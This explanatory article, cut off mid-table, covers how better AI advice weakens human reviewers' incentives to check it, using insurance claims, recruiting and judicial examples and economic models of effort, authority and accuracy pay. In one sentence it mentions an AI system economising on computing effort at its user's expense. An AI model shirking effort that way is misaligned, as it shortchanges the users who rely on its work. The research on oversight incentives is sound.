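# How automation changes people's incentives to exert effort and judgement, and how those incentives bias measures of human agency

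## What effort, judgement and agency mean when people work with AI

In a growing number of jobs, an AI system proposes an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. The person is there to catch mistakes, which takes the work of opening the file, reading it and comparing it with the system's answer. How much of that work people do depends partly on what they gain by it, and the gain shrinks as the system improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation, and economists have since taken it up with their own methods. These researchers study whether automation changes how much effort and judgement people put into a decision and, if it does, how that affects measures of human agency, such as the rate at which people overrule the machine.

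### A claims desk

Project Nemo, which the insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, is a simple example of this arrangement. It handles claims under A$500 for food that spoils when bad weather cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a customer with A$250 of ruined groceries. Seven AI programs process the claim. One confirms that the policy covers spoilage, one looks for a weather event that matches the claim, and others check for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. The last writes a summary for a claims professional, who reviews it and decides on the payment. The steps before the professional's review take less than five minutes.

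AI advice is an answer, score or draft that the reviewer may accept, change or reject. Scrutiny is the effort she puts into checking the advice before she acts. An override is a final decision that differs from the advice, and over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. The AI error rate, *p*, is the share of cases in which the advice is wrong.

Suppose she opens the policy and looks up the storm before clicking "approve", while a colleague clicks "approve" straight away. If the advice was right, the company's records show a correct payment approved by a person in both cases, and the employer can't see that only one of them checked. Software can log how long a file was open, but someone can leave a file open without reading it.

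People can sign off on decisions with almost no review. According to internal records obtained by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna used one review system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The fairly crude software matched diagnoses against a list of accepted tests, and former employees described signing its denials in batches without opening a patient's file. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims unexamined. If the records are right, though, Cigna could see how little effort its doctors were making, because it sent them a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared. Regulators could not see this, and neither could patients, who got a letter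 with a doctor's name on it.

### Moral hazard

Economists have a standard way to describe the reviewer's position. The principal is the party who delegates a job and benefits when it goes well, here the insurer. The agent is the party who does the job and bears the effort, here the reviewer. When the principal cannot observe effort, the agent has reason to cut corners, and so works less hard than she would on a project of her own. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, give this as the meaning of moral hazard. (They also apply it to the AI system itself, which may economise on computing effort at its user's expense. In what follows the "agent" in this economic sense is always the human worker.)

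The term "moral hazard" does not imply bad character. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language account of work that won that year's economics prize, illustrates it with a driver who may become a little more careless because their car insurance covers every loss. Moral hazard arises only when two sides' interests conflict and one side cannot fully observe what the other does. A reviewer who minded a wrong payment as much as her company does would read the file without any added incentive. If their interests did differ but the company could watch her read, it could pay her for reading.

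When an employer cannot observe effort directly, it pays for something it can count. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. For example, strong rewards for closing more insurance claims per hour can draw effort away from reading them carefully, which is harder to measure.

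### When checking pays

A simple rule captures the reviewer's choice. She checks when

*p* × *d* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the AI error rate, *d* is the chance that checking catches an error if there is one, *v* is what catching it is worth to her, and *c* is what the check costs her in time and trouble. The left side is the average benefit of one check. Most checks find nothing, so the rare catches have to pay for all of them.

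Suppose she catches four errors in five when she checks (*d* = 0.8), a catch is worth $20 to her, and a check costs her $0.50. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.80, so she checks. If the AI improves until it is wrong in 1% of cases, a check is worth only $0.16, so she stops checking. The break-even point is an error rate of just over 3%.

The $20 is her stake, and the company's may be much larger. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company $250.

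| AI error rate | Worth of a check to the reviewer | Worth of a check to the company | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.80 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| 1% | $0.16 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 0.1% | $0.016 | $0.20 | $0.50 |

At a 5% error rate, both the company and the reviewer want the check done. At 1%, the company wants it but the reviewer doesn't, which is a case of moral hazard. At 0.1%, errors are so rare that reading every file wastes the reviewer's time and the company's money. A fall in scrutiny is therefore a problem over some range of error rates, but sensible below that range.

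The company can counter this in the middle range. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the company could raise *v* above $62.50, for instance through accuracy pay, which depends on whether her final answers are correct. Or it could cut *c* below 16 cents by putting the policy clause and the weather record next to the payout figure. *v* also depends on blame, pride and the dread of an angry customer. Workload raises *c* because time spent on one claim is taken from the rest of the queue, and Allianz built Nemo for the weeks when storms leave its staff with a surge of claims.

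In the example, a 5% error rate means that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. The reviewer checks every claim, corrects 40 of the errors and lets 10 through. At a 1% error rate, 10 claims are wrong, and she checks nothing and lets all 10 through. The same number of mistakes reaches customers in both cases, but her overrides fall from 40 to zero, even though her skill and her authority to override have not changed.

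That drop in her own effort is effort crowd-out, a fall in a person's effort caused by the presence or quality of AI advice. It does not always do harm. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment in which people saw an AI's probability estimate while judging whether statements were true or false. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of the information they gathered themselves.

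The rule assumes that all claims are alike and that the reviewer knows *p*. But she acts on the error rate she believes in, and if she has stopped checking, she has few ways of finding out that she is wrong. Formal economic models relax some of these assumptions. Firms also choose which cases a person sees. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software alone processed 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025, and cases where the system is uncertain go to human experts. If the system is also wrong more often in those cases, *p* for the cases the experts review is well above the system's average.

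### Authority, capacity and exercised control

A person can have the right to decide without effectively controlling the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the source of the usual terms for these, formal authority and real authority. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each choose how hard to work at finding out which of several projects is best. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. If she has informed herself, she picks the project she likes most. If she hasn't, she approves what he proposes, because their interests overlap enough to make his proposal better than her blind guess. In that case he has real authority, although the formal authority is still hers.

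The algebra is close to that of the checking rule. Let *E* be the chance that the boss is informed, *e* the chance that the subordinate is, *B* the value to her of her best project, and α the fraction of *B* she can expect from his favourite project. Her payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, minus the cost of her effort. Before that cost, her marginal gain from raising *E* is therefore *B*(1 − *e*α). As the subordinate becomes better informed and his aims move closer to hers, *e*α approaches 1 and she has almost no reason to learn anything herself. If an AI system takes his place, 1 − *e*α corresponds roughly to *p* in the checking rule. The claims reviewer is thus both the insurer's agent and the boss in relation to the AI. Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates, since an overloaded boss endorses projects that a better-informed boss would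 have turned down.

When judging human agency, it helps to divide real authority into capacity for control and exercised control. Capacity is what a person could detect and change if she had good reason to try, and exercised control is what she does detect and change under the incentives she faces. In the checking rule, capacity is reflected mainly in *d*, while exercised control depends on the whole inequality. If *c* is too high, even someone with an excellent *d* can end up exercising no control.

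A reviewer might approve 200 claims in a row for several reasons. Her manager may reverse every rejection, so that her authority is only formal. She may have worked from summaries for so long that she can no longer read a policy. She may read policies perfectly well but have nothing to gain from doing it. Or all 200 claims may have been sound. The log of her decisions is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. The first case calls for a change of rules, the second for retraining, and the third for a change in pay or workload. The fourth needs no remedy.

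Formal authority is the easiest of these to write into a rule. In January 2026, Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, began using AI to help review requests for certain treatments in six states. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that under this pilot, known as WISeR, licensed clinicians must make every decision to refuse payment. Private insurers likewise say that AI does not deny care. Stacie Sutter, quoted in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, accepts that this is technically true but points out that the software determines which requests reach a clinician and in what condition they arrive. Sutter works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who are on the opposite side of these disputes from insurers. The point still holds logically, because a clinician's right to refuse payment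 is no evidence of how much she finds out about a request before refusing it.

### Automation bias and complacency

The worry about people who stop checking is older than current AI. By the 1990s the aviation industry had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error, and psychologists began to ask whether automation also caused new errors. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied what they called automation bias, which has two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without verifying it or despite evidence against it.

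Skitka took an early measurement in *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they kept a marker on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 among students without it. It gave a wrong instruction on six others, and students followed 3.92 of those instructions on average. The aided group still averaged more correct responses over the whole session, 88.67 against 83.68.

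This could be inattention or a sensible way to spend limited effort. The students took part for course credit, so missing an event on a gauge had little consequence for them. Without the aid, they had to watch the gauges to respond to any event. With it, they could get most events right by following prompts, while the moving target needed their constant visual attention. But checking a gauge took little effort, and the students underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%. If they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong and had a perfectly accurate gauge in front of them, it is hard to argue that they were carefully weighing effort against accuracy.

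Complacency, a related term, refers to poor monitoring of automation that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

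These findings fit an account based on attention, and several also fit the checking rule. Competing tasks raise *c*. An instruction to be careful leaves *p*, *d*, *v* and *c* roughly unchanged, so a person who had good reasons to skip checks would keep skipping them. A reviewer whose mind wandered and one who decided the file was not worth opening both leave a quick approval, no override and occasionally a missed error, so an observer cannot tell them apart from this record.

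Raising the stakes should distinguish a reviewer who chooses not to look for errors from one who is unable to catch them. If a large bonus is offered for every error caught, the reviewer who had been choosing not to look will start to look. A reviewer who looks hard and still misses errors is limited by her attention or skill. The test is somewhat imprecise, because money can improve attention up to a point, and a habit of not looking may have begun as a choice years earlier.

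Another approach is to calculate the pattern of looking that best balances the effort of looking against the consequences of missing something, then compare people with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation. In that model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability did not justify looking less. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less well by this standard. But the standard depends on the weights the modeller gives to looking and to missing something, and in a real claims office an outside observer rarely knows how much effort looking takes or what consequences a miss has for the reviewer.

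## Economic models of why people check AI output

Economists get around this difficulty by assuming how burdensome effort is and how much a mistake matters, then working out what a person would do under those assumptions. An employer can't use these models to measure how burdensome a particular reviewer finds checking, but they separate the reasons she might have for not checking. They also show that a more accurate AI can lead to worse final decisions, a possibility that the simple checking rule left out.

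### How better advice can lower accuracy

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) combines such a model with an experiment on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter must accept or reject a job candidate, who is either suitable or unsuitable. Her payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. An AI system gives her a score between 0 and 1, which she uses to update her estimate of the probability that the candidate is suitable. Economists call this updated probability her posterior. She can act on it straight away, or first study the application and learn whether the candidate is suitable, which reduces her payoff by *C*.

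If *C* = 0.1, checking always leaves her with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. When her posterior is 95%, accepting the candidate unchecked is worth 0.95 on average, so she doesn't check. When it is 85%, accepting unchecked is worth only 0.85, so she does. Likewise, she rejects a weak-looking candidate without checking at 5% but checks at 15%. In general, she checks only when her posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. This is the checking rule applied to one case at a time, where a check never misses an error (*d* = 1), catching an error is worth 1, and *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong about this particular candidate.

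A more precise AI moves the posterior probability that a candidate is suitable closer to 0 or 1. If half of all candidates are suitable, the odds that a candidate with score *s* is suitable are (*s*/(1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹, where *a* measures the AI's precision. With *a* = 2, a score of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1, or a posterior of 75%, and the evaluator checks. Raising *a* to 4 increases the odds for the same score to 27 to 1, or a posterior of about 96%, which is high enough that she no longer checks.

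So better advice crowds out effort, and over part of the range accuracy falls too. When the scores carry no information, she checks every candidate and gets them all right. When the AI is perfect, she checks nobody and again gets them all right. Anywhere in between, she acts on some advice that is very likely right but not certain, and some of it turns out to be wrong. Accuracy is therefore U-shaped in the AI's precision. Dell’Acqua proves this in general terms. With *C* = 0.1 and an even split of candidates, the formulas give these figures:

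| AI error rate | Candidates she checks | Final decisions that are wrong | Her payoff, net of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 0.94 |
| 6.3% | 20% | 1.1% | 0.97 |
| 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.98 |
| 0.8% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

In the model, halving the AI's error rate from 25% to 12.5% raises the share of wrong decisions from 1.0% to 1.6%. This increase is the effect the model is named for, but it is necessarily small because the decision-maker never acts on advice that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

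The values in the last column rise with each row. She gives up a little accuracy and saves a lot of effort, so better AI always leaves her better off. Whether anyone should worry about the lost accuracy depends on how much the employer loses from a bad hire. If the employer loses exactly as much as she does, and cares about her effort as well, the drop in accuracy is worthwhile for both of them.

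Much of the U-shape also depends on the assumption that effort guarantees a correct answer. If checking is perfect, skipping a check can only lower accuracy. Suppose instead that a recruiter who studies an application gets it right 90% of the time, still at a cost of 0.1, and follows her own conclusion. She now checks whenever the AI's answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. Skipping the check lowers accuracy only when that chance is between 80% and 90%, because above 90% the AI's answer is more reliable than hers. Under the same formulas, accuracy starts at 90% with an uninformative AI, dips to about 89.5%, returns to 90% once the AI's error rate has fallen to 25%, and rises from there. Dell'Acqua notes that imperfect effort turns the U into a J, though with these numbers the initial dip is only about half a percentage point.

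Dell'Acqua's result on algorithm aversion, the tendency to underrate an AI's accuracy, also depends on the assumption that checks are never wrong. In the model, recruiters who distrust the AI make better decisions because distrust leads them to check its advice. But a recruiter who is right 90% of the time could make worse decisions by rejecting advice that had a 95% chance of being correct.

### When a check can be partial

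Dell'Acqua's recruiter must also choose between learning the whole truth and learning nothing, and the effort required to learn it doesn't depend on how much she already knows. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) let the decision-maker gather as much or as little information as she likes, with effort that depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. They prove that when a question has only two possible answers, AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, whatever the payoffs and however many actions she can choose from.

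For example, a recruiter might start out 50% sure that an applicant is suitable and find it worth reading the application until she is 90% sure either way. If the AI moves her to 70%, she keeps reading until she reaches 90% or 10%, so she ends up as sure as she would have been alone. If the AI moves her to 95%, she stops, but she is already surer than her own reading would have made her. In Dell'Acqua's model, the same recruiter working alone would have reached 100%, because the model allows only a full check, so stopping at 95% counts as a loss.

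Which model fits depends on whether the work allows partial checks. A reviewer can stop halfway through a claims file once she is fairly sure, but a doctor must either order a biopsy or not.

Harm becomes possible again when there are three possible answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whom to treat. Thirty per cent of patients are mild cases who gain a little from treatment (a payoff of 1), 10% are severe cases who gain a lot (3), and treatment harms the remaining 60% (−3). Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. The doctor can run tests to tell the groups apart, and more revealing tests cost more.

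Now suppose an AI flags every severe patient and nobody else. The doctor treats all the flagged patients without testing them. Treatment would harm two in three of the rest, and the possible gain to the mild cases is too small to justify testing, so she neither tests nor treats anyone in this group. Before the AI, the severe cases made testing worthwhile, and the tests also led her to treat about 44% of the mild cases. With the payoffs and costs in Chen and colleagues' example, the average benefit per patient falls from about 0.36 to 0.30. The doctor's payoff, which subtracts the cost of testing, rises from about 0.12 to 0.30.

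The advice in this case is never wrong, so an audit of the AI's errors would find none. But it answers the most valuable part of the question so well that she stops asking about the rest. Chen and colleagues also prove that wherever some advice does harm, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. The U-shape therefore still occurs with partial checks, but only for questions with more than two possible answers.

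### Who has the final say, and whose stakes count

An employer who wants to keep people engaged might give them the final decision. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The employer can give the final decision to a person or to an AI whose choices are closer to what the employer wants. But the employer may also want the person to investigate the options, and the person has little reason to do so if the AI can set aside their findings. In their model, an employer who values this effort is more likely to give the person formal authority, invests less in making the AI reliable, and may even pick a somewhat biased AI. Formal authority is partly a way to motivate effort, as it can be in Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate.

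Authority over a decision gives people little incentive to check advice that is nearly always right. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter has the final say on every candidate, but when the AI's error rate is 0.8%, she looks into only one in fifty.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how closely to check the result. The worker and the institution have separate stakes. In the main numerical illustration, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also bears 30% of the worker's effort costs.

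Two workers can both have accurate, unbiased beliefs about the AI and still differ in whether they check its output. For the first, doing the task herself has a disutility of 2.5, so she can expect a payoff of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. If she hands it to the AI and approves whatever comes back, she can expect 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. If she is poor at spotting errors, she approves the output without checking, and the value of her work to the institution drops from 6.75 to 4.9. A colleague who is much better at spotting errors also hands the task over, but she finds checking worthwhile. Her success rate rises to about 80% and the value of her work to the institution rises to about 8.5.

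Skill and incentive are hard to separate in this model. A worker whose skill at detecting errors is below a certain cut-off does no checking, because even the first minute would find too few errors to justify the effort. She has some capacity for control but exercises none, though higher stakes would lower the cut-off and might lead her to check. A worker who never checks also switches abruptly from working to delegating. She does the task herself as long as its cost to her is below 1.4, and delegates all of it once the cost is higher. A small change in workload may therefore explain why a conscientious employee suddenly starts approving everything.

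### The price of paying for correct answers

When reviewers have too little stake in the outcome, a firm can pay them for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this gets more expensive as the AI improves. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may therefore rationally delay adopting the better AI, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers attentive. It may do so even when a vigilant person working with the best AI would produce the best results.

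Yin, Su and Li (2026) formalise this in two theorems in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A worker reviews AI advice that is wrong with probability *p*. She chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost of *c*(*e*). If the advice is wrong, she corrects it with probability *q*(*e*), which corresponds to *d* in the checking rule. The employer can't observe *e*, only whether her final answers are right. A final answer is wrong when the AI errs and she misses the error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

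The simplest version has *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so effort of 0.5 catches half of the AI's errors and costs her 0.125. If the employer pays her *R* dollars for each correct answer, her expected pay is *R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)). More effort raises her expected pay at the rate *Rp* and her cost at the rate *e*, so she increases her effort until the two rates are equal, at *e* = *Rp*. To get effort of 0.5, the employer must pay *R* = 0.5/*p*, which is $5 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%.

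At an AI error rate of 1%, she earns an average of $49.75 per task. She would still average $49.50 if she approved everything without looking, so her checking adds only 25 cents to what she earns from the AI being right.

Yin and colleagues prove a similar result for any effort and cost curves of the usual shape. If pay is linear in the number of correct answers, and the worker is risk-neutral (she cares only about her average pay), then the expected payment needed to keep her effort above a given level is at least a constant times 1/*p*. Spot checks don't lower this payment, because an employer who audits one answer in ten has to make the reward ten times larger when it does audit. Their second theorem covers every rule that pays more for more correct answers, including bonuses for reaching a target and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. For a risk-neutral worker, the lower bound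 on expected payment then rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*. This bound grows far more slowly, only tripling when *p* falls a hundredfold from 10% to 0.1%, but it has no upper limit.

The result depends on the employer being unable to take money from the worker, and fines would remove the problem. At an error rate of 1%, base pay of 37.5 cents per task and a $50 fine for each wrong answer give her the same incentive to make an effort as a $50 reward for each right one. The employer pays 12.5 cents per task on average, which equals the cost of her effort. Few people would review files for cents at the risk of a $50 fine. However, blame, dismissal and lawsuits work a little like fines. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model the legal version, in which a rule divides liability for damage between an AI's maker and its user.

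The proof of the general theorem also assumes that the payment rule stays fixed as the error rate *p* falls. An employer who knows *p* can adjust the rule and spend much less. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of about $82 for a perfect batch of 100 tasks also makes effort of 0.5 the reviewer's best choice, and it costs about 50 cents per task instead of $49.75. At 0.1%, a bonus of about $824 for a perfect batch of 1,000 costs about the same per task. However, the employer must find out whether every answer in the batch is right, and an employer that could do so cheaply would hardly need a reviewer. The reviewer must also accept losing the whole bonus over one missed error in a thousand tasks. Accuracy pay therefore need not become infinitely expensive in theory, but the affordable version requires information that employers usually lack.

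### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose solving this problem by rewarding the worker for finding seeded errors, which are mistakes the employer deliberately puts in the AI's output. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's answer with one that it knows to be wrong, and it pays a bonus *b* if the worker corrects it. The worker can't tell which tasks contain seeded errors, so she chooses her effort as though any task might.

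In the same example, her expected bonus is ρ*be* and her optimal effort is *e* = ρ*b*. If 5% of tasks contain a seeded error and each correction earns $10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the average bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per task. Neither result depends on the AI's error rate. In terms of the checking rule, the employer has set a minimum for the error rate that the reviewer faces.

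The two schemes compare as follows when both aim at effort of 0.5:

| AI error rate | Accuracy pay per task | Seeded-error bonus per task | Accuracy pay per real error caught | Seeded-error bonus per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.75 | $0.25 | $95 | $5.30 |
| 1% | $49.75 | $0.25 | $9,950 | $53 |
| 0.1% | $499.75 | $0.25 | about $1 million | $530 |

The last column still grows tenfold each time the AI's error rate falls tenfold, because the worker spends the same effort to find fewer real errors. Seeded errors stop the employer from paying for the AI's correct answers, but they don't make real errors more common. If a wrong payment costs the company $250, as in the claims example, the scheme is worth running at an error rate of 1% but not at 0.1%.

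To create the errors, the employer also needs control over what the worker sees, or a supply of tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, along with the correct answers. In live work, it must remove each planted error before anyone acts on it, for example before an insurer pays a claim based on it. Data labelling, where people correct an AI's labels for pictures or text, is a much easier setting, and the one Yin and colleagues have in mind. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data, assuming that workers follow the effort formula, which real workers may not do. The scheme reached a given statistical precision for roughly 70% to 80% less money than the alternatives.

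Workers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors. Suppose a reviewer can spot half of them at a glance. Only about 2.6% of the tasks that look ordinary to her then contain a seeded error, and her effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.26. She still collects the bonuses for the errors she recognises, so her record makes her look more careful than she is. Yin and colleagues suggest seeding real mistakes that the AI made in the past and someone corrected, because these look like its other mistakes. They add that recognition matters less in work such as proofreading, where finding a problem takes most of the effort. A reviewer who has to read the text properly to notice a planted error has already done the checking the employer wanted.

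Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that building AI systems with predictable weak spots could also reduce the cost of motivating reviewers. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and all of its errors fall in one recognisable tenth of them. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so effort of 0.5 there requires a reward of $5 per correct answer instead of $50, and the reviewer can safely skip the other nine-tenths because they contain no errors.

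### When adequate work becomes easy

AI can also raise the price of effort by changing how hard different kinds of work are for the worker. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes all work easier but helps most with work that is merely acceptable. For example, anyone can now get a passable draft in seconds, but making it reliable still takes reading and thought.

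Suppose high effort always produces good output and low effort produces it 60% of the time. Before AI, high effort costs the worker 4 and low effort costs her 2. The firm pays a wage *w* for good output and nothing otherwise. She chooses high effort if *w* − 4 is at least 0.6*w* − 2, so the firm must pay at least 5 to get high effort. AI then cuts the cost of high effort to 3.5 and of low effort to 1. By the same calculation, the firm must now pay at least 6.25, although the work has become easier.

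At that price the firm may stop paying for high effort. If good output is worth 12 to the firm, keeping the worker careful brings a profit of 5.75, while a flat wage of 1 for low effort brings 6.2, so it chooses the flat wage. Both sides are worse off than before AI, when the firm's profit was 7 and the worker's pay exceeded the disutility of her effort by 1. Now her pay only offsets that disutility. A firm that foresaw this might prefer to keep the AI out, but Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt it on their own will still do so. In their account, firms redesign jobs around narrower, more standardised work, with less room for discretion and checking. A worker in such a job would rarely overrule the AI, even if she still had the skill to do so, because her employer had stopped paying her to use judgement.

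### When advice makes disagreement risky

The models so far assume that a person who finds an error corrects it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) studies people who may follow the AI even when they have good reason to override it. For example, a judge must decide whether to release or jail a defendant. Jailing someone who would have behaved causes a loss of *c*₁, and releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear causes a loss of *c*₂. Without advice, she releases the defendant if she estimates the risk to be at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), which is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

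Now an algorithm recommends jail. If she releases the defendant and it goes wrong, she bears an extra loss Δ for going against the recommendation. Her cut-off for release falls to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ). With *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1 and Δ = 2, it drops from 50% to 25%. If she puts a defendant's risk at 40% after taking the algorithm's information into account, she now jails someone she would have released without the extra loss. That loss could come from her institution, through an audit or a public outcry. It could also be psychological, if she treats the recommendation as a reference point and feels a loss more sharply after departing from it.

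McLaughlin and Spiess work through a stylised case in which the judge and the algorithm each hold half of the relevant information. With *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1, a judge working alone decides wrongly in 25% of cases, and using good advice properly halves that rate. An extra loss of 2 for releasing against a jail recommendation raises it again to about 14%. If the judge cannot bear to go against the advice in either direction, she always follows it, and the error rate returns to the 25% she would have had alone. They prove that in other cases advice can make decisions worse than having none. They propose issuing fewer of the recommendations that the judge fears overriding, and having the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure, which leaves her free to use what she knows.

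This judge agrees with the machine because disagreeing is dangerous. The model assumes she gets her own information without effort, so a bonus for closer reading would not help, since she has already read the file. If reading takes effort, the danger may also lead her to read less. A judge who expects to follow a jail recommendation unless the evidence against it is overwhelming has less to gain from looking for such evidence.

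Workers may also have reasons to withhold their knowledge from the AI. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model a worker who can train an AI to imitate her, for instance by supplying examples or rating its output. Training has no direct cost to her and makes the work better or easier. Let π₁ be the chance of a good result when she works hard with the AI, π₀ the chance when the AI works alone, and *k* the cost of her effort. To get her to work hard, the manager has to pay her *k*/(π₁ − π₀) for each good result, which leaves her with *k*π₀/(π₁ − π₀) on average after subtracting the cost of her effort.

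Suppose a good result has probability π₁ = 0.9 if the worker makes an effort and π₀ = 0.6 if she doesn't, and her effort costs her *k* = 1. Her expected pay then exceeds that cost by 2. If training the AI raises π₁ to 0.95 and leaves π₀ unchanged, results improve but her surplus falls to about 1.71, because good results are now stronger evidence of her effort and the manager can pay less for them. If training instead halves the cost of her effort, her surplus also halves. She gains only if the AI improves faster on its own than it does with her. If π₀ rises to 0.75 and π₁ to 0.95, her surplus rises to 3.75, but the manager will pay for her effort only if a good result is worth at least 23.75 more than a bad one, up from 10. If the difference in value is between 10 and 23.75, training the AI leads the manager to stop paying for her effort and rely on the AI alone.

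Wu and Sundararajan conclude that a far-sighted worker will often train the AI too little, while a short-sighted one may train it too much and lose her job to it. The same reasoning could apply to overrides if a firm uses reviewers' corrections as training data. A reviewer might fix fewer of the AI's mistakes, or fix them without explaining how, because she fears for her job and not because finding them takes effort.

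### Incentives to learn

These models take what a person knows as given, or let her decide how much of it to share. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how that knowledge changes. A good decision in their model combines general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, with knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how much risk one can bear. Someone who studies a question learns about both and adds a little to the shared general knowledge. Other people get most of the benefit of that contribution, so nobody fully considers it when deciding how hard to study.

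AI advice tailored to the individual replaces much of what people would have learned about their own circumstances, so they study less and contribute less to general knowledge. If they cut back sharply and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can disappear entirely. Even excellent personal advice is then little use, because nobody has the background to apply it. On this account, people are best off with AI of intermediate accuracy. In its summary of the work, the MIT Stone Center describes a corresponding policy of temporarily halting such AI while general knowledge recovers, then permanently capping its accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, help at any level of AI accuracy.

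That is a drastic policy to base on a model that leaves out a good deal. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, so no older people can pass on what they know. Robbins argues that adding them would change the results about stability. Professions with compulsory training are also less exposed, as the MIT Stone Center acknowledges in its summary, because people in them keep learning whether or not AI leaves them an incentive to. The evidence cited in the summary, falling activity on sites such as Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, is suggestive at most.

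The same mechanism can operate on a smaller scale, without a collapse of public knowledge. A claims reviewer who has no reason to read policies this year may be worse at reading them next year, which would lower *d*. Her low override rate would then reflect her choice not to read at first, and her loss of skill later.

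## Experiments that change pay and stakes

These models assume that people check more when they have more to gain from checking. Experimenters can test this by giving everyone the same AI advice and randomly assigning people to different payment schemes. If the better-paid group overrides more of the AI's wrong advice without a similar rise in overrides of right advice, the other group had some capacity for control that it wasn't using. A higher override rate alone would not show this, because people who trust the AI less will override it more often whether it is right or wrong.

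### Accuracy pay and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found this pattern with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each participant solved seven puzzles and could consult a chatbot on six of them. Hidden instructions, randomly varied between puzzles, made the chatbot either give the correct answer or argue confidently for the tempting wrong one.

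For the third study in the series, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. They paid 238 of them 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | Control group | Pay and feedback |
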